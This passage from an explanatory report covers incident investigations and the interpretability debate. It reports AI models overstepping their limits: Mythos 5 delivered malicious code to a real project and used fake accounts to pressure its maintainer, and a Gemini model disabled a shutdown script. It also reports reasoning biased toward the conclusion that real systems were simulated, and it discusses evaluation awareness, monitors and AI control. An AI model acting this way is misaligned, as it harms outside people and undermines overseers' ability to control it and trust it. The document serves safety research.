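The most useful evidence against the original claim came from black-box experiments. Researchers showed each tool output that Mythos 5 had received during its incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the researchers asked the copies directly, while the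 original model had to raise the question itself. But the original model described the outputs as simulated in 72 per cent of cases, so its not raising the question explains only part of the gap.

Another experiment tested whether the model kept going partly because it had already started. The researchers replayed points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped in 40 per cent when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

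The researchers also read the activations, using natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool called the template lens. The lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. If both tools indicated the same concept, the researchers took this as meaningful evidence that the model represented it. They found weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

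Anthropic writes that it still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This ranking is slightly odd, since the chain of thought had already misled the company once in this case. The answers also varied with how researchers presented the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary follow-up answers and in 27 per cent when researchers described the question as a private note. Replays and activations don't depend on the model's honesty, but small choices in their setup can change the results. So far, activations have supported conclusions that Anthropic could reach in other ways, and have not settled a question by themselves.

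### Two analyses of the UK institute's incident

UK AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The model's internet access was deliberate this time, and the institute found no real harm. Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses on the same day in October.

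Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) based the institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on what the models wrote and did. In long tasks, software routinely replaces an agent's transcript with a summary when it gets too long, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

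After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Someone who only questioned the model would have concluded that it understood the situation and could be trusted to stop.

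The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, which a human programmer who uses Claude would also have. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Since random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, the researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

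They then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

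Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models do much better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models simply recognised the test.

There is evidence for both explanations. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. When Anthropic replicated its own incident, Opus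 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on Opus 5.5 could help resolve this disagreement. If researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector and the attacks returned, better training could not be the whole explanation. If nothing changed, the case for better training would be stronger but not conclusive, because the vector might have missed some of the awareness. A replay that edits only text can't settle the question, because a model that suspects a test can also suspect any hint that the situation is real.

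### What outsiders can use

Access strongly affected which questions each investigator could answer. Unlike ordinary customers, UK AISI could read the full chain of thought of every model it tested, including OpenAI's, and run the models without their cyber safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues write that reading the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the incident at all, but that they don't know how to verify it, because the model under investigation produced it. They suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but say they lack the information about training needed to test this.

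Anthropic had that information and still found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't rise over training, so the training tasks apparently did not reward it directly. An outsider who could only query the model could not have looked for this pattern and would have had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Outsiders also need access to a model's activations to use probes, verbalizers or steering. They often need its training data to find the cause of a flaw, as with Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

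Time and the right to publish matter almost as much. METR had to go back to OpenAI twice, once to ask how it had compiled the transcripts and once to get a more complete set. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations from the raw chain of thought to thirty, although the private version contained more than a hundred. METR was allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, except in cases noted in the text. METR also admits it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

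Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with an option to extend. It also agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of the text, but checking its claims about the activations requires access to the weights.

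Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, this kind of access depends less on an emergency. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire and Transluce are known for tools that read a model's internals, but they can use those tools on OpenAI's strongest models only if their agreements include access to activations. An evaluator with only transcripts can do the kind of work METR did in August but can't repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

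### Methods by stage

| Stage | Question | Best-supported method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Does the model misbehave in tests? | Automated behavioural tests, with a person reading the worst transcripts | Finds nothing in situations that nobody thought to test |
| Before release | Does it behave well only because it suspects a test? | Steering against evaluation awareness | Doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour in real use |
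| Training | Is the model learning to cheat? | Monitoring reasoning and actions, without rewarding the verdict | The model may leave the evidence out of its reasoning |
| Use | Is a user asking for prohibited help? | A probe, with a language model checking uncertain cases | False alarms on harmless look-alikes, and attackers who adapt |
| Use | Should this agent's next action go ahead? | A live text monitor that can block actions | Short, simple acts leave little evidence, and mistaken reasoning can excuse harm |
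| After an incident | What happened? | Full transcripts, checked against independent logs | Too much text for people to read, and possibly altered records |
| After an incident | Why did the model do it? | Edited replays together with the chain of thought, with activations as supporting evidence | The model may behave differently in a replay |
| After an incident | What in training caused it? | Searching the training data and testing changes to training | Usually only the developer can do it, and it may find no single cause |

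## How much mechanistic understanding safety needs

Investigators in those cases rarely needed to understand a mechanism. Anthropic cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score by subtracting a single vector, and METR reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face from text. Some researchers expect such methods to stop working as models become more capable, and think people will then need to understand how models work in much more depth. Others think that understanding is out of reach or will come too late to help. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped treating full understanding as their main goal.

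### Why behaviour might not be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for deep understanding in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a check-up that worked like a brain scan and had a good chance of revealing whether a model tended to lie, seek power or misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*. Amodei thought the full check-up would probably take five to ten years to develop, but that AI with the abilities of a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

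The argument is that behaviour can mislead and a capable model may conceal its aims, so we can tell whether it is safe only by examining its internals.

Behaviour can mislead because testers see only a sample of it. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, how they computed it wouldn't matter, because both would do the same harm. But few people in this debate dispute that real tests cover a tiny share of the possible inputs and that a dangerous model could pass every test.

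A model that has an unwanted aim and understands its situation has a reason to hide that aim by behaving well during tests. Companies also work hard to make a model's output sound like a friendly assistant, while training shapes its activations only indirectly. Research models with a planted secret often reveal it in conversation, but nobody has spent years refining what those models say, so black-box methods may look better in research than they would in practice.

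Anyone who says that only the internals can settle the matter is claiming that they contain evidence missing from the behaviour and that people can read this evidence well enough to rely on it. A model can defeat a behavioural test by acting differently when someone is watching, but Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that this doesn't obviously defeat a reading of what the model computes. Henry's example is the attack on Hugging Face. METR relied mostly on what the agents had written, although the agents had altered some of it, and its 91-page report never mentions activations. METR couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told it that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

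The attack is also a reason to use simpler methods. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

### Interpretability makes mistakes too

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed the whole argument but rejected its last step soon after Amodei's essay appeared. He agrees that behavioural tests can't rule out deception, but he thinks people who make this point often forget to ask whether interpretability can. Its tools miss some features, misdescribe others, and work poorly on the many special cases and half-learned habits that a model may contain. Researchers have no independent record of what a model computes, so they can't easily tell how much they have missed. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations in ways the tools can't read. Nanda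 argues that finding a deceptive mechanism would be valuable, but that failing to find one would be little evidence that none exists.

One suggested way round this is to run only the part of a model that people understand. If researchers could account for 99.9 per cent of the model, they could leave out the other 0.1 per cent, along with any deception it contained. Other researchers replied that the best explanations in 2025 accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they described. Even a nearly complete explanation could miss something, because a feature's label may not quite match its meaning, and the feature's exact strength may carry extra information.

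A successful experiment can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda gave the example of the ROME paper, which edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But when asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome" if the prompt had mentioned the tower first. The edit had probably drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. This matters to a developer who wants to release a model's weights without its knowledge of bioweapons, because anyone with the weights can undo suppression much more easily than they can retrain the model on the subject.

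Nanda therefore wants to layer several imperfect safeguards. He suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90 per cent of dangerous cases would meet it, because only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the cases would get past all three. But if 2 per cent of dangerous cases could get past all three for the same reason, the safeguards together would stop only about 97.9 per cent, and improving any one of them would hardly help. So interpretability could be worth adding even if it were less accurate than a text monitor, as long as it failed on different cases.

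This is still a fairly optimistic view of the field. Nanda told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. He also made an exception to his pessimism for the case where huge numbers of AI researchers work on interpretability, because he didn't feel able to predict what they might achieve.

### Can a short explanation fit a huge model?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the search for mechanisms itself. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), they point out that a large model can take up a terabyte, while people can grasp only a vastly shorter explanation. They doubt that a model can be compressed that much. They see a neural network as a complex system, like the weather, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of small interactions.

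Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that saliency maps and SAEs disappointed many of their early supporters. They add that DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question, and that the resulting partial explanation held up less well when the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and uses them to monitor or steer a model. This lets researchers skip individual neurons and circuits, much as a forecaster can ignore individual air molecules.

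The best reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that people can explain one behaviour without compressing the whole model. Anthropic's rhyme study, for example, needed only a handful of features and experiments. Nanda compares the field to biology, which has few elegant laws, though biologists have learned a great deal about organisms too complex to understand completely. The 2026 work on neurons also suggests that a model's parts are less mixed than many researchers believed when Hendrycks and Hiscott were writing.

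This reply works when the question is why a model did a particular thing. It doesn't help much with the claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because that claim is about the whole network. The size objection still applies to that claim, especially as larger models use more neurons at each token.

Representation engineering also has a reliability problem. When a reader cited a deception probe that was 95 to 99 per cent accurate, Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Probes later misclassified a Boeing spokesperson's honest answer as a lie, which supports his caution.

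### DeepMind turns to measurable tasks

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it would no longer aim for near-complete reverse-engineering, a change it had been making for about a year. Each project should instead serve a long-term safety goal, which the team calls a North Star, and show results on a "proxy task", a test that researchers can run on current models. If the goal is to expose a model that schemes against its developers, the proxy task might be an auditing game in which researchers try to discover an aim planted in a model. Nanda presented the idea in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and opened with Anthropic's steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful work.

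The team gave several reasons. Current models already show behaviour that safety researchers could once only imagine, which gives researchers more to study directly. Very capable AI may arrive fairly soon. The field's practical successes had come from partial understanding, while complete understanding still looked far away.

The team's own experience with SAEs also mattered. It had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it further would make possible. The team learned more when it tried SAEs on concrete tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where an ordinary probe did better.

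DeepMind's researchers also recommend trying the simplest method first, and give an example from their own work. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of mathematics problems and told it that its machine would shut down before it had finished. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that the apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time, and they ended the project without examining its activations.

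That explanation is causal but not mechanistic, because the cause it identifies is an ambiguous prompt. It was enough to answer the safety question, but it relied on Gemini writing down its reasons.

The team kept more of the older programme than the word "pivot" suggests. It still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, and supports complicated new methods if simpler ones have failed at a worthwhile task. It allows researchers to follow their curiosity, but suggests they stop after a couple of weeks to check whether they are making progress. It doesn't say that others should give up on reverse-engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on it.

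### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that over the previous year the team gave more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

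The two companies made similar moves for partly different reasons. DeepMind's team had found that reading a model's text often worked well enough. Anthropic's team worries that this will stop working, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. The year's cybersecurity incidents also created demand for people who could investigate what a model had been "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey regards such questions as natural ones for interpretability.

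According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the update, Anthropic says that methods for monitoring a model's internals are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, though they can reveal problems that black-box monitoring misses. By that account, the company's interpretability tools are still well short of the goal Amodei set for 2027. Sina also reports that AI research agents have made some early progress in locating parts of a model connected with misaligned behaviour.

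Anthropic kept a programme of basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. Some of it is at a higher level than single features or circuits. For example, the company has studied whether a model has something like a global workspace, a privileged set of representations that it can use in later reasoning and put into words. The older work on components has also continued, and Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons came out only weeks before the update.

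### Does planning for results prevent discoveries?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that how DeepMind chooses projects will steer people away from the most important ones. Ngo argues that deep scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the benefits of mechanics or evolution before they had the theory, and considering only plans that might work within ten years. Ngo sees the change as part of a wider pattern in which safety researchers settle for small reductions in risk and stop trying to understand intelligence itself, but considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the other work in that pattern.

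Several people replied that most progress in any field comes from small steps, and that a series of them could reduce the risk a lot without "solving" alignment. DeepMind's researchers had expected the objection and partly agree with it. They accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want some people to keep doing it, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. But they think researchers enjoy this work so much that too many will choose it anyway, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical.

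Another reply was that scientific curiosity also helped produce the dangerous technology. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve measurable results. Ngo admitted that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight.

The history of interpretability offers some support to both sides. In the rhyme study, Anthropic's researchers might never have found the planning features if they had used a proxy task built on what they expected. DeepMind's SAE work, however, was guided by a clear metric rather than open-ended curiosity, and the team later decided the metric was the wrong one. The team warns that a proxy task can go wrong in the same way. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a carelessly chosen benchmark.

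Lindsey's group took a middle course well before it changed its own priorities. DeepMind's researchers say the group picks an interesting question, tries whatever tools seem promising, and uses an objective task mainly to check the answer at the end. They consider the group unusually successful but don't expect most researchers to get the same results with so little structure.

### Two ways to keep score

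A critic made a related charge in 2026. Research on a model's internals can succeed by teaching people something about the model or by improving a safety measure, such as the number of lies detected. Pragmatic interpretability is meant to do both, but the critic expects researchers to favor the safety measure because it gives a clear number. They would then take on the extra burden of working with activations while competing with black-box methods that avoid it. The projects that survived would be those that outperformed the black-box methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

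The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder, which provides no mechanistic explanation and may invent too much to be a safe monitor.

DeepMind's researchers had already answered part of this charge by pointing out that a task can test understanding directly. A researcher with a hypothesis about how a model works can use it to predict something surprising about the model's behaviour, then see whether it happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check the findings from their autoencoder audit of Claude Opus 4.6. For example, the autoencoders' descriptions that mentioned Russian led them to faulty training data. An unreliable tool can therefore lead to a reliable explanation, though here the explanation came from the data and not from a mechanism inside the model.

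The charge is stronger for comparisons with black-box methods. In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internals did worse than the best methods of eliciting text from it. A manager who trusted that result could reasonably stop funding the internal tools, even though the main reason to develop them is that models' text may become less informative. A benchmark of models whose text is still revealing can't measure how useful the tools would be if that happened. A fairer test would include models whose text reveals very little, and would score methods on explaining failures as well as finding them.

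### What research could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether methods for reading internals will work on the largest models and whether written reasoning will stay informative. The answers are largely independent, and together they determine what evidence developers will have.

| | Written reasoning stays informative | Written reasoning stops being informative |
|---|---|---|
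| **Internal methods scale** | Developers can check text and internals against each other | Internals become the main evidence of a model's aims, as Amodei expected |
| **Internal methods don't scale** | Text monitors do most of the work | Developers have to rely on watching actions and limiting what a model can do |

Progress in internal methods is hard to measure. Longterm Wiki estimates that people understand less than 5 per cent of a leading model's computation, but researchers have no agreed way to measure this. A more useful figure would be how often investigators can find and explain naturally occurring flaws in a large model, with a benign model included to count false alarms.

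Progress may also now depend less on people. AI agents already label neurons cheaply and carry out audits, so Nanda's exception for AI researchers has become a practical question. Commercial interest is growing too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. This interest could bring the work more money and computing power, but it isn't evidence that the methods will scale.

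Recent news about monitoring written reasoning has mostly been bad. In July 2025 Nanda said it was wonderfully convenient that models "just think in English", but also very fragile. Since then, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's, and Anthropic has found that Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out a chain of thought. These findings increase the need for internal methods without making those methods more accurate. Some researchers in AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers, already plan for the bottom right of the table by designing safeguards that assume nobody can read the model's reasoning.

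### Time and assurance

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what to do, often because they disagree about when dangerously capable AI will arrive. If it is two years away, a research programme that needs ten is little help, and it makes sense to improve existing probes and monitors. If it is twenty years away, too much work on current models could leave the field without the theory it needs later. Amodei himself expected the brain scan to arrive some years after the systems for which it would be most needed. AI systems that do research might close that gap by speeding up interpretability, but people would first have to be able to trust their work.

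People also differ over how much assurance is enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of what a company currently offers. Its argument rests on separate claims, each with its own degree of confidence. It concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, the way the company trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

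This may reassure someone who compares it with having no safety argument at all, but not someone who wants the confidence engineers have in a bridge. Nanda's argument implies that interpretability can't supply that confidence either. For AI far more capable than people, Nanda sees three options: people can decide not to build it, hope that less powerful AI systems doing research find better methods first, or go ahead without fully reliable safeguards. With the methods available in 2026, insisting on a mechanistic guarantee before such a system is built amounts to arguing for delay.
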